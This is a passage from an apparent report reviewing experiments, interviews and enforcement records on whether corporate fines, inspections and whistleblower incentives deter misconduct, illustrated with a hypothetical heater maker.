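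Simpson and colleagues cite research finding a reasonable correlation between what people say they would do and what they do, but they acknowledge that critics dispute this. The vignette studies are probably more useful for comparing influences on a manager than for predicting how many offences a given fine would prevent.

### A fine that also falls on a colleague

Huo and Sooy's *The Effect of Sanction Target on Managers' Compliance with Regulations* describes an experiment in which participants' decisions cost them real money. In each of 123 groups, three students played a manager, a coworker and an investor. The rules required the manager to give the firm's whole profit, worth 5 Canadian dollars, to the investor. The manager could give all of it, 80% or nothing, and kept three quarters of whatever he held back. An audit took place half the time, and it led to punishment only for managers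 who gave nothing.

The fine was either $2 or $5. The manager gained $3.75 by keeping everything, so doing so was profitable on average even with the higher fine. In some groups, only the manager paid the fine. In others, the manager and the coworker each paid the full amount, which represented a penalty on the firm.

| Manager's choice | Fine on the manager alone | Fine on manager and coworker |
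|---|---|---|
| Gives the investor everything | 24% | 9% |
| Gives 80%, enough to avoid a fine | 47% | 71% |
| Gives nothing | 29% | 20% |

When the fine also threatened the coworker, more managers did just enough to avoid it and fewer obeyed the rule in full. The managers also reported concern for the coworker's welfare but not the investor's. Huo and Sooy suggest that a manager who gives 80% can tell himself he is protecting a colleague, and so forget that he is taking money from the investor. In the heater example, a manager might run only the tests the regulator checks and feel that he has done right by his team.

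Huo and Sooy conclude that fines on firms can lower the quality of compliance. But by the percentages in the table, investors received on average about 66% of the profit when the fine fell on both people and 61% when it fell on the manager alone. The drop in managers who gave nothing could be due to chance, so the higher average doesn't show that fining the firm works better, but it does make it hard to say that investors were worse off.

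The experiment also differs from a real corporate penalty because the manager always paid the full fine himself, while a real fine on a company may cost the responsible manager nothing. The experiment therefore tests the effect of hurting a colleague as well. The participants were about 19 years old on average, and we can't learn much from a $5 fine about how someone would act when they might lose a career.

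### When a fine becomes a price

The best-known evidence that a fine can backfire comes from ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay when parents collected their children late. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, recorded the number of late parents for four weeks. Some of the centres then charged 10 shekels per child when a parent was more than ten minutes late. Lateness increased over the twelve weeks of the fine and did not fall back after the centres dropped it.

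Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation is that parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, but came to see the extra time as a service they were buying once they could pay for it. Parents may also have worried before the fine that the centre would do something worse, and then learned that being late cost only 10 shekels. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) notes that the original data were weekly averages for each centre. They can't show whether many parents changed their behaviour or a few became late much more often.

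The same thing could happen in a company only if managers were obeying the safety rule partly out of a sense of duty before the fine existed. They would also have to see the fine as settling the matter, which is easier if it is small and doesn't bring a recall, a criminal record or the loss of a contract. The fine would also have to affect the people who feel the duty. The same parent feels guilty about being late, decides whether to leave work on time and pays the fine. At the heater maker, the engineer may worry about the customers while a lawyer estimates the fine and the shareholders pay it. The engineer might still feel a sense of duty, but others in a meeting could give her objection less weight after the lawyer has estimated what the violation would cost.

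The experiment compared no fine with a small one, but most safety violations already carry some penalty. Its result therefore gives no reason to expect more violations when a regulator raises a fine from $1 million to $10 million.

A later French case also shows that fining late parents doesn't always backfire. Late pick-ups fell in the first year after a city introduced fines at its municipal day-care centres. The city had involved parents in preparing the scheme and justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the centre could exclude the child as a last resort. Because the city did all of this together, it's unclear which part made the difference. A regulator could copy much of the scheme by explaining whom a violation endangers, scaling the fine to the company's size and keeping the power to withdraw a licence.

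### Choosing not to learn about the harm

In all of the experiments above, people knew what harm their choice would do. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, let participants avoid finding out. Participants chose between two options, one of which paid them slightly more. When they could see that this option left another person much worse off, they usually gave up the extra money. In a second version, they saw only their own payments. The option that paid them more might hurt the other person or might be better for both, and they could find out which for free by clicking a button.

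Many participants didn't click, and selfish choices became more common. Some may have been in a hurry or not cared. But people in the first version had mostly been generous when they could see the harm, so at least some of those who didn't click would probably have chosen differently if they had looked.

Nobody in this experiment faced a fine or a lawsuit for knowing, which suggests that strategic ignorance doesn't depend on legal risk. A manager may avoid a safety report because he wants to launch the heater and still think of himself as a decent person, which is easier if he hasn't read about the fires. Liability for what he knows gives him a second reason not to read the report, but removing that liability would leave the first reason in place.

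Participants stayed ignorant by doing nothing, so the result applies most directly to a manager who has to ask for the test results. If the engineer sends him the full report and he must sign it before launch, he has to take active steps to avoid knowing the results. Requiring this sign-off removes the easiest way to avoid thinking about the customers, though it can't make him care about them.

The experiment leaves out much of what makes ignorance tempting or dangerous in a company. Reading a long report takes time, and asking for one may leave an email that a prosecutor can later find. A manager who doesn't read it may also have to deal with the fires. The experiment can therefore show that people avoid information even when it is free, but not how often managers do so. Court records from real companies, discussed later in this report, are better evidence of that.

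### Passing the decision to someone else

A manager who does receive the report can still leave the decision to a subordinate. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested whether delegating a decision protects a person from punishment. One participant could choose between a fair and an unfair division of money, or let a second participant choose. The unfair division benefited both of them at the expense of two others, who might then get the chance to punish them.

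When the first participant chose the unfair division himself, he received most of the punishment. When he delegated the choice and the second participant chose the unfair division, the second participant received most of it. The prospect of shifting blame was also a strong motive for delegating.

At the heater maker, a senior manager could insist on the launch date, forward the engineer's report and tell the project manager to use his judgement. If houses later burn, people may blame the project manager, although the senior manager created the pressure and had the same report. Personal penalties that depend on who made the final decision would encourage senior managers to delegate in this way. A penalty on the company is the same whoever approved the launch, and a duty of oversight can apply to senior managers who left the decision to others.

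Delegates in the experiment were free to choose the fair division. A project manager who expects to lose his job if he delays the launch has much less freedom. People who know this might put more of the blame on his superior, but outsiders often see only who signed off on the launch.

The laboratory participants also decided alone, usually once and with strangers. In a company, colleagues can make misconduct easier by treating it as normal, or harder by objecting. In one version of Simpson and colleagues' analysis, an instruction from a superior nearly doubled the odds of being willing to offend, but the result was borderline and disappeared in the full analysis. None of these experiments included anyone like the engineer, who knows about the hazard and can keep raising it after the manager ignores her first report. Other researchers have studied whether people in her position speak up.

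## Experiments and interviews on why warnings do not travel up a company

The heater engineer's report may have to pass through several managers before it reaches anyone with the authority to stop the launch. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, the economist Williamson (1967) modelled how much is lost as information goes up such a chain and instructions come down.

### How warnings disappear between levels

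In Williamson's model, α is the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. A company with *n* levels has *n* − 1 links between them, so if α is the same at every link, the fraction carried out at the lowest level is α^(*n* − 1). *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) gives an example with unequal links. If 90% of a top manager's instructions reach the middle manager intact and 95% of those reach the worker, the worker receives 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the original instructions.

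Williamson used this to explain why companies don't keep growing. If every manager has ten subordinates and α is 0.8, adding a level multiplies the production workforce by ten but useful output by only eight.

The same arithmetic applies to warnings. Suppose the heater report must pass through five people, each of whom passes it on with probability 0.8. It reaches the top with probability 0.8⁵, or about a third, although nobody in the chain is especially negligent. The table shows what happens if the chain changes.

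| Chain | Calculation | Warnings that reach the top |
|---|---|---|
| Five people, each passing on 80% | 0.8⁵ | 33% |
| Five people, each passing on 90% | 0.9⁵ | 59% |
| Three people, each passing on 80% | 0.8³ | 51% |
| Five people, one of whom passes on only 20% | 0.8⁴ × 0.2 | 8% |
| Five people at 80%, plus a hotline that carries 30% | 1 − (0.67 × 0.7) | 53% |

These numbers are only an illustration. The hotline figure is also based on the assumption that a warning blocked by managers is as likely as any other to reach the hotline. That may be too optimistic, because an engineer who is afraid to tell her boss may not trust the hotline either.

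A warning can also change as people pass it on. Williamson relied on experiments by Bartlett, who had people repeat a passage to one another along a chain. Names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few retellings, and some conclusions were reversed. When 18 people copied a drawing of an owl, each from the previous person's copy, the result was a recognisable cat. Participants often thought they had left out only unimportant details. At the heater maker, "two units caught fire" could become "some test results are still under review" without anyone meaning to hide the fires. Williamson expected some information to be lost even when subordinates want exactly what their superiors want.

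Marris and Mueller argued in 1980 that effective monitoring could keep the losses from compounding, and van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that a copy can't be more faithful than its original. This is a good reply if each manager hears only from the level below, but an executive can also bypass the chain by asking for the engineer's own report or visiting the test laboratory.

### Reluctance to give bad news

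People may keep bad news to themselves even when they have nothing to fear. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser designed an experiment in 1970 to test whether people avoid passing on news simply because it is bad. They tried to rule out other explanations, such as the recipient's past treatment of the messenger or an obvious reward or punishment for delivering the message. People were still more reluctant to pass on bad news than good. Psychologists call this the mum effect, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages".

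*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) reports an experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. In every city except Madrid, people returned more of the cards with good news than of those with bad news, but only when the news was important. The finders didn't know the recipients and had no career to protect.

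A later experiment with 309 participants, *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, compared good and bad news across face-to-face conversation, text messages and email. People were more reluctant to share bad news than good, and the channel made no difference. A private fear of distressing the recipient fitted the results better than a wish to look good. If this also holds at work, the engineer may not find it much easier to give her manager bad news in writing than in person.

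These experiments involved little or no hierarchy, and hierarchy may make the problem worse. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reviews older research in which subordinates played down negative information when reporting to superiors. The evidence is inconsistent, but people seem to do this most when they badly want promotion or don't trust their supervisor.

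### What employees keep back, and their reasons

Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 full-time employees from part-time MBA classes at a large urban university for 25 to 45 minutes each. Of these employees, 30% worked in financial services. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with a superior. Only about half were generally comfortable raising problems.

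People most often kept silent about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% mentioned. Another 35% mentioned problems with how the organisation worked, and 20% mentioned ethics or fairness. One man at a non-profit organisation said that he and his colleagues generally didn't tell project directors about holes in the research process.

| Reason for silence | Share of the 40 employees |
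|---|---|
| Lack of experience or seniority | 32.5% |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| A hierarchical or unsupportive organisation | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Worry about harming someone else | 20% |
| A poor relationship with the supervisor | 20% |

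Fear of retaliation ranked below several milder social fears, but these fears are hard to separate in practice. Employees expected a "troublemaker" to lose colleagues' trust and cooperation, then struggle with the job, and finally miss promotion. One research engineer kept quiet because he didn't want to lose the access a partner at his firm gave him to a lot of information.

Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 suggested that colleagues knew about the same issue and also felt uncomfortable raising it. This affects the arithmetic above. If ten engineers know about the heater fault, and each has an independent one-in-three chance of getting a warning to the top, at least one will succeed about 98% of the time. But if they report through the same managers and have all watched what happened to the last person who complained, their chances aren't independent, and ten engineers may be little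 more likely than one to get a warning through.

The study is better evidence of the reasons people give for staying silent than of how often engineers hide hazards. The sample was small, the interviewees were relatively young and inexperienced, and people with a story about silence may have been more likely to volunteer. One uncomfortable subject was enough to count someone among the 34, and much of what people withheld concerned pay or careers rather than danger.

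### Unspoken rules about speaking to superiors

In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied the beliefs people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. In the first of their four studies, interviews at a large corporation, employees were reluctant to offer even suggestions meant to help the company. They then used a survey to test whether the beliefs were common elsewhere.

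From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012), a blog summary of the research, lists five beliefs that helped to explain silence:

- The boss will identify with whatever the employee criticises.
- An employee needs solid data or a solution before speaking up.
- An employee shouldn't bypass the boss.
- An employee shouldn't embarrass the boss.
- Speaking up has negative consequences for the employee.

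Employees can follow these rules without feeling afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson's observation that speaking up can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place". An employee who thinks this way may never consider whether the law would protect her.

The rule about solid data is probably the most dangerous for safety. If two heaters out of 500 smoke in a test, the engineer may wait to report it until she knows why, and by then the heaters may be on sale. The rule against bypassing the boss may also stop her from using a hotline. A company could avoid both problems by requiring her to report every failed test, explained or not, to someone outside the project, so that staying silent, rather than reporting, would break the rules.

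Managers can also weaken these beliefs, but it may take more than one good supervisor. *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* drew on 89 interviews in four units of a high-tech multinational and concluded that leaders from supervisors to senior managers influence whether people feel able to speak.

### Which causes a law could change

Most of these findings concern people who stay silent because they fear punishment or believe nothing will be done. People may also stay silent because they do not recognise that what they know matters. A law that helps with one of these causes may do nothing about the others.

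A ban on retaliation can reduce the fear of dismissal or demotion, provided employees believe that someone will enforce it, but it can't make colleagues invite an engineer who reports a problem to lunch or share information with her. Confidential reporting could better protect her from being labeled negatively, because colleagues wouldn't know who made the report. Milliken and colleagues recommend it for sensitive subjects. It works less well when only one person ran the test, since colleagues can guess who reported the result.

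Protecting employees who speak up also gives them no reason to do so if they think it is pointless. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys by Morrison, See and Pan, one of them of healthcare workers, in which a sense of powerlessness played a key role in silence. A legal duty on the company to investigate and answer each safety report would address that powerlessness more directly, as would a route to a regulator who can stop sales. A corporate penalty could also make an engineer's report harder to dismiss if the company would pay far more for ignoring a written warning than for never receiving one. But the same rule encourages strategic ignorance, where the company avoids receiving such warnings.

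Neither protection nor a reward will prompt someone to report a risk she hasn't recognised. A complaints clerk might record one scorched plug and think it trivial, without knowing that three other offices have recorded the same thing. Keeping staff apart can have a similar effect. In *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, Collier writes that employees at the blood-testing company Theranos found it difficult to piece together the scope of its problems. A penalty on the company has an advantage here, because the company can combine the four complaints and no individual clerk can. It could pay for a shared database, or for someone to look for patterns. Whether it does so depends on the problem in Arlen's model, which is that looking for hazards can also produce evidence against the company.

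The interviews can't show how common this cause is, because researchers asked people to recall times they had decided to stay silent, and the clerk never made such a decision.

### Experiments with rewards and duties to report

Lawmakers can reward people who report, protect them, give them a duty to report, or make them liable if they don't. *The Incentives Matrix* (Feldman and Lobel, 2010) compared these approaches in experimental surveys of a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees. These participants were more like the people such laws affect than student laboratory subjects are, but their answers had no personal consequences, such as dismissal.

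In a laboratory experiment with real payments, Schmolke and Utikal (2016) let one participant gain money at others' expense and gave an insider the chance to report it to an authority. Rewards, fines for not reporting and even a simple command to report all increased reporting, and fines had the strongest effect. Insiders harmed by the misconduct were more likely to report it than those who were unaffected or profited from it. This is discouraging because the people in a company who know about a hazard often profit from the product through their pay or shares.

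Fining engineers who stay silent could increase reporting among people who already know of a hazard but reduce the number who find out about one. The insiders in the experiment already knew about the misconduct. At the heater maker, the state would have to prove that the engineer knew of a hazard, so her easiest way to avoid the fine might be not to run the extra test.

*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) studied employees who benefit from their firm's wrongdoing. Participants were put into three-person firms, while six others played the public. A manager could break the law to benefit the whole firm at the public's expense. An employee could then report the manager, who automatically paid a penalty. Reporting cost the employee money, but in some versions a reward more than made up for it. In some versions, members of the public could also send the whistleblower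 a smiling or frowning face, and the researchers varied whether the public knew how much money the misconduct had cost them.

In an experiment by Butler and colleagues, rewards substantially increased reporting of corporate fraud. The prospect of public approval or disapproval increased reporting when the public could see the harm and reduced it when they couldn't. This prospect affected left-leaning participants but not right-leaning ones. Butler and colleagues concluded that the law should reward people who report corporate fraud and shield them from public scrutiny when the harm isn't obvious.

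An engineer who warns about a heater before its launch, when no house has burnt yet, is in the situation where public judgment discouraged reporting. Publicity might encourage her to report after the first fires, but the warning would be less useful by then. A frowning face is much milder than a newspaper story, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

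Fiorin, in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, found that rewards can also discourage reporting, because some people have moral objections to being paid for harming others. In his field experiment, employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education could confidentially report whether colleagues had come to work. He randomly varied whether reporting an absence earned money and whether employees thought their reports would have consequences. One group saw examples of the penalties absent colleagues might face.

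The results may differ because of whom the employees were reporting. In Butler and colleagues' experiment, they reported a boss who had harmed the public, whereas in Fiorin's they reported fellow workers for missing work, which they probably saw as less serious. The heater engineer's situation resembles both, because she would be protecting customers but might also end the career of someone she works with every day. A reward seems safer where the harm is serious and the blame falls on a senior person, though no experiment here varied those two factors directly. Later field data on hotlines and rewards are a better test of how such programmes work in real companies.

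Rewards can also change what the employer does. Collier describes a model by Zheng in which companies respond to very high rewards by sharing less information internally, so employees learn too little to report anything and whistleblowing falls. This result is theoretical and gives no reason to reject moderate rewards. However, the experiments couldn't have detected the problem, because the researchers decided what each employee knew.

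### When people disagree about whether the risk is real

In Butler and colleagues' experiment, the manager had either broken the law or not, and the employee knew which. Safety warnings are rarely so clear. An engineer may think that two heaters smoked because of a faulty connector, while an equally competent colleague thinks that someone set the test voltage too high. If the manager believes the colleague and ships the product, he may have weighed the warning and made a mistake, or he may have chosen the opinion that suited his launch date.

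Managers also have to filter, because many concerns turn out to be unfounded. Suppose staff raise 100 concerns a year, of which five are real hazards, and each of five levels of management passes on 80% of the real ones and 50% of the others. On average, between four and five concerns reach the top, and about a third of those are real, compared with one in twenty of those staff raised. The executives get a much more useful list, but more than three of the five real hazards never reach them. If everyone passed on everything, all five would arrive among 95 false alarms, and the executives might still miss them.

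A fine for silence or a large reward for reporting would probably bring a company more false alarms as well as more real warnings. Its value would depend on whether anyone had the time and expertise to tell them apart. Experiments that count only how many people report can't measure this trade-off, since every extra report is an improvement when the misconduct is certain.

Interviews have a similar gap because they usually record only one side. A man in the entertainment industry told Milliken and colleagues that the trouble was his superiors' "inability to hear me". They may never have listened, or they may have listened and thought he was wrong. To find out, a researcher would need to know what both sides believed at the time, and why. Companies seldom record this unless a rule requires them to write down the engineer's objection, the manager's answer and the evidence each had.

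## What companies did after fines and inspections

Unlike surveys and laboratory games, enforcement records show how real companies behaved after a penalty. Researchers usually compare a company's recorded violations before and after a fine, or compare fined companies with others, but both comparisons can be misleading.

### Why recorded violations are hard to interpret

Suppose a factory commits ten safety violations a year and inspectors find 30% of them, so its record shows three. After a fine, the factory commits only six, but inspectors come more often and find 60% of them, so its record shows three or four. The fine appears to have achieved nothing, even though the factory commits 40% fewer violations. The record could also improve without any reduction in danger if the factory learned to hide its violations.

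Levine (2012) points out that better record-keeping can make safety appear to be getting worse, in his testimony to a congressional subcommittee, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. In the late 1980s, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few large plants for keeping poor injury records. Reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled.

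Inspectors often visit workplaces that have had an accident or a complaint, so a simple comparison with other workplaces makes inspections look harmful. Comparing the same workplace before and after an inspection makes inspections look more effective than they are, because an injury rate that jumps usually falls back soon afterwards even without an inspection.

Statistical adjustment may not remove these errors. The *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that studies which match inspected workplaces with similar ones can still be highly inaccurate. Adjustment still matters, though: *When and Why Do Plants Comply?* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2005), a study of American paper mills in the 1980s, found the expected link between enforcement and compliance once it allowed for how regulators choose their targets.

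### What reviews of the evidence found

Sally Simpson, who led the vignette study about Lee, also led the first systematic review of this research, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014). Simpson, Rorie and colleagues searched the literature up to summer 2012 and found 265 eligible studies, many of which didn't report enough data to use. They accepted experiments, surveys and official records, and included studies of what people said they would do as well as what companies did.

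To combine such different studies, they converted each result into an effect size, a number on a common scale. For graded measures, such as the number of inspections, they used a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For comparisons of two groups, they used the difference between the groups' averages, in standard deviations. They then sorted the results by type of intervention, by whether the data described people, companies or regions, and by whether the study followed them over time. Within each category, they averaged the results, giving more weight to more precise studies.

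The table shows results for companies. A positive number means less offending, and an average is statistically significant if its confidence interval excludes zero.

| Intervention | Type of effect size | Estimates | Average | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions | Correlation | 10 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Punitive sanctions | Group difference | 5 | 0.20 | −1.10 to 1.50 |
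| Punitive sanctions | Correlation over time | 2 | −0.05 | −0.12 to 0.01 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Correlation | 18 | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Group difference | 8 | 0.87 | 0.44 to 1.30 |
| Several interventions together | Correlation | 6 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

Punitive sanctions, such as fines and convictions, had no significant effect on companies by any of the three measures. Combining several interventions had a small but significant effect on both companies and individuals. Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) found much the same in *What Works?*, a later analysis of 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Regulatory policy had a significant effect on companies in some types of study but not all, and only mixed interventions had a consistent effect. They recommended combining interventions, and thought that regular inspections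 with some cooperation or education could have a large effect.

The 2014 data can't show that mixtures work better than sanctions alone, because the averages (0.11 for mixtures and 0.08 for sanctions alone) are close and their intervals overlap almost completely. Simpson and colleagues also classed a study as "mixed" if its researchers had merged several measures into one score, for instance by adding up answers about the chances of prosecution and of inspection, even if no regulator had combined anything. A merged score might predict behaviour better simply because it better measures how threatened people feel.

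Most of the averages came from fewer than ten estimates. Where Simpson and colleagues could make the comparison, deterrence was weaker in experiments than in other designs, and weaker in studies that controlled for other influences than in those that didn't. Official records also mostly showed less deterrence than people's own reports. Only 0.6% of the effect sizes concerned consumer safety, which works out to one estimate out of about 160, so the review provides almost no evidence about companies like the heater maker.

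CrimeSolutions, a Justice Department website that rates ways of preventing crime, used the 2014 review to label corporate deterrence strategies "Ineffective". That label is too strong, because an interval from −1.10 to 1.50 is compatible with a large benefit, a large harm or no effect. For regulatory policy, the website cites the 18 correlations, which showed no effect, but omits the eight group comparisons, which showed a strong effect.

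A newer review, *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026), examined 33 studies that followed companies over time. Many companies offended occasionally, while others offended often or never. Kluin and colleagues described the studies in words rather than pooling their results, partly because most of the underlying data weren't available. They say it is still unknown how criminal, civil and regulatory action together affect a company's offending.

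### Inspections chosen at random

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. The random selection let researchers study the effects of inspections much as they would in a clinical trial. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012, *Science*) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but weren't picked.

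Inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries, and the cost of compensating injured workers fell by 26%. The reduction in injuries appeared to last at least five years, the longest period studied. The researchers avoided the problem with companies' own injury records by using figures from the workers' compensation system. They found no sign that inspections put companies out of business or reduced employment, pay or sales, although the estimate for sales was too imprecise to rule out a fall of several per cent.

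This experiment is the best evidence here that enforcement makes people safer, but it tested inspections, not fines. According to Levine, companies may have improved because they fixed a cited violation, because the inspector told them something useful, or because the visit made them think more about safety. Only the first explanation depends much on a penalty. In the other two, the inspection brings information to people who can act on it, as a good internal warning would.

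The companies were also small, with about 34 employees on average and a single site. The manager an inspector meets at such a workplace may know the machines and be able to pay for a repair. An inspection might have less effect in a company where several levels of management separate the engineer from the executive. Gray and Shadbegian similarly found that mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections, though they responded more to other enforcement actions.

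### When one company's penalty changes what others do

Levine's comparison doesn't measure how the possibility of an inspection affects companies that weren't inspected. If inspecting one factory also made uninspected factories nearby more careful, the difference between the inspected and uninspected groups would understate the benefit. Economists call a penalty's effect on the punished company specific deterrence and its effect on other companies general deterrence.

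*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) measured the effects of fines and inspections using monthly pollution reports from 217 large American pulp and paper mills, whose permits limited what they could discharge into the water. In the year after a regulator fined one mill, the chance of a violation fell by about two thirds across the state. Almost all of this drop came from other mills, which improved nearly as much as the fined one. By the second year, the effect on other mills had shrunk to about 27%.

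In an average month, just over 2% of mills were in violation, so a two-thirds reduction would bring the rate below 1%.

Larger fines seemed to add little. Shimshack and Ward found that a 10% larger fine went with a further fall of only about 1% in violations. These results suggest that mill managers paid more attention to whether the regulator fined anyone at all than to the size of the fine, whereas in Becker's model rarer but larger fines deter just as well. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection reduced violations less than an extra fine.

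The mills reported their own pollution data, so they could have responded to a fine by reporting less pollution instead of causing less. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported higher discharges when an inspector was present, which would suggest that they underreported at other times, and found no significant difference. They also point out that employees can go to prison for deliberate false reporting. The fines, which fell on the companies, might have worked less well if the employees who wrote the reports had faced no personal risk.

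Regulators did not time fines at random, so a state that fines a mill may also be getting stricter in other ways, and the analysis can't fully separate the two. Still, even a comparison without statistical controls showed 62% fewer violations in the years after a fine. In a later paper, Shimshack and Ward found that enforcement also led mills to pollute less than their permits allowed. This can make sense even for a company that cares only about money, because discharges vary unpredictably and a safety margin prevents accidental violations.

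In 2009, OSHA began issuing press releases about workplaces that received penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. A factory with a $39,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $41,000 penalty, but only the second was likely to appear in the local news. This allowed researchers to separate the effect of publicity from that of the fine, and *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the cutoff to study how a press release affected other workplaces.

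After an OSHA press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces within about three miles of the one it named, according to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of Johnson's study. Other research found that a typical inspection reduces later violations at the same site by 48%. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match a single press release. In slides from 2022, he reports that the effect extended up to 50 kilometres and was stronger where local newspapers were healthy. Injuries also fell, so the nearby workplaces probably didn't just get better at hiding violations.

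Employers improved a lot after a press release where unions were strong, but the summary reports no improvement where unions were weak. In Johnson's explanation, bad publicity helps workers demand safer conditions, and employers make changes to avoid a costly dispute. This is one of the few field results that involve the people who know about a hazard, and it suggests that a penalty may have more effect when those people have the power to use it.

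But those workers were demanding protection for themselves, while the heater fires threaten customers the engineer will never meet, who have no union inside the company.

### Companies that offend again

Companies that break the law repeatedly are evidence against the idea that fines deter. Lund and Sarin (2021), in *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, looked at public companies that American prosecutors charged more than once between 2001 and 2018. These companies were much larger than those charged only once. Their fines were about twice as big on average but tiny relative to their assets or number of employees. Lund and Sarin suggest that large companies may treat such fines like parking tickets. They add that a company's share price usually falls when prosecutors file charges, but recovers quickly and tends to rise when the fine is announced.

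Models that treat fines as a business cost would predict this pattern, but company size alone could produce much of it. Suppose every division of every company has a 5% chance of being prosecuted over some period. A company with one division will probably not be prosecuted, while a company with twenty has about a one in four chance of two or more prosecutions, even if its divisions behave no worse. To show that small fines cause repeat offending, researchers would need to compare companies of similar size that paid different fines.

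Lund and Sarin also found a steep rise in repeat offending over the period. Some of the rise may come from the dates they used, since a company prosecuted in 1999 and again in 2002 would count as a first offender. Other possible signs of rising misconduct also increased: banks' reports of suspicious activity involving insiders, consumers' complaints about financial products, and whistleblowers' tips to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. Lund and Sarin acknowledge that people may have become more willing to report, especially as the SEC pays large rewards. The American government publishes no corporate crime rate that could settle the question, and they mainly recommend that it start measuring one.

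They also want prosecutors to charge more individuals. They cite Brandon Garrett's finding that only 34% of deferred prosecution and similar agreements from 2001 to 2014 came with charges against any individual, and that most of those charged were low-level employees.

These agreements may affect companies differently from convictions. A guilty plea leaves a company with a criminal record, but prosecutors usually have little to do with the company afterwards. A deferred prosecution agreement often requires a new compliance programme, changes to the board or an outside monitor. In the working paper *Crime and Punishment*, Shirley (2023) compared what happened after each. She began with 212 settlements by American public companies, including agreements under which prosecutors never filed charges.

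| Later outcome | After a deferred or non-prosecution agreement | After a guilty plea |
|---|---|---|
| Another federal prosecution | Less likely | No similar reduction |
| SEC action over the company's accounts | Less likely | No similar reduction |
| Violations of federal, state or local regulations | More likely than after a guilty plea | Less likely than after an agreement |
| Weak internal financial controls, after a financial crime | Less likely than after a guilty plea | More likely than after an agreement |

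The agreements might have improved only the parts of the company that prosecutors and monitors were watching. This explanation fits a finding by Gallo and colleagues, cited by Shirley, that companies had fewer regulatory violations while a monitor was in place and more after the monitor left.

Other explanations are possible because prosecutors decide which companies get an agreement and don't publish their reasons. In Shirley's sample, they settled 84% of financial cases with agreements, whereas guilty pleas were more common for environmental, food and drug offences. A company that prosecutors trusted enough to offer an agreement may have been less likely to offend again anyway. Shirley compares each company with its own past, which removes differences between companies that stay constant over time, but she describes her results as associations rather than effects of the settlement.

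Uncertain dates also weaken the result for regulatory violations. Her source gives only the date each case ended, so she assumes the violation happened two years earlier. She estimates from other data that the average gap is between two and four years. If a company settled with prosecutors in 2010 and a regulator closed a separate case in 2012, she would count the violation as happening in 2010, after the settlement, even though it may have happened in 2008.

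Most of the outcomes Shirley measured concern financial reporting or law enforcement in general, so they provide little evidence about product safety. Her sample also ends before Boeing's 2021 agreement over the 737 MAX.

### Hazards that inspectors can and can't see

Fines and inspections had the clearest effects at paper mills and dangerous workplaces, where violations are fairly easy to identify. A mill measures its discharge every month and compares it with the limit in its permit, so both the manager and the regulator know whether the mill has exceeded it. According to Shimshack and Ward, a well-maintained mill rarely exceeds its limit by accident. When the state fines a nearby mill, managers know they can usually prevent a violation at their own mill by slowing production or repairing equipment.

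The heater maker has no such number. Two of 500 heaters smoked in a test, and the engineers disagree about the cause. A fine on a rival whose heaters caught fire might make the manager more nervous, but he still wouldn't know which engineer is right. A fine for his own heater would also come years after the launch, whereas a mill manager may have to answer for last month's discharge while still in the same job. So fines may prevent frequent, measurable violations much better than rare, disputed ones. This is an inference from how the cases differ, because no study here compared the two kinds of hazard directly.

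It would be hard to study whether penalties prevent rare disasters. Suppose 1% of companies cause a serious product disaster each year, and a new penalty cuts that to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, researchers would need about 4,700 company-years with the penalty and as many without it. Shimshack and Ward had almost 33,000 monthly observations of an event that happened regularly. Few industries have enough disasters to study this way, and only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. If a study of rare disasters finds no effect, the penalty may have failed or the study may have been too small.

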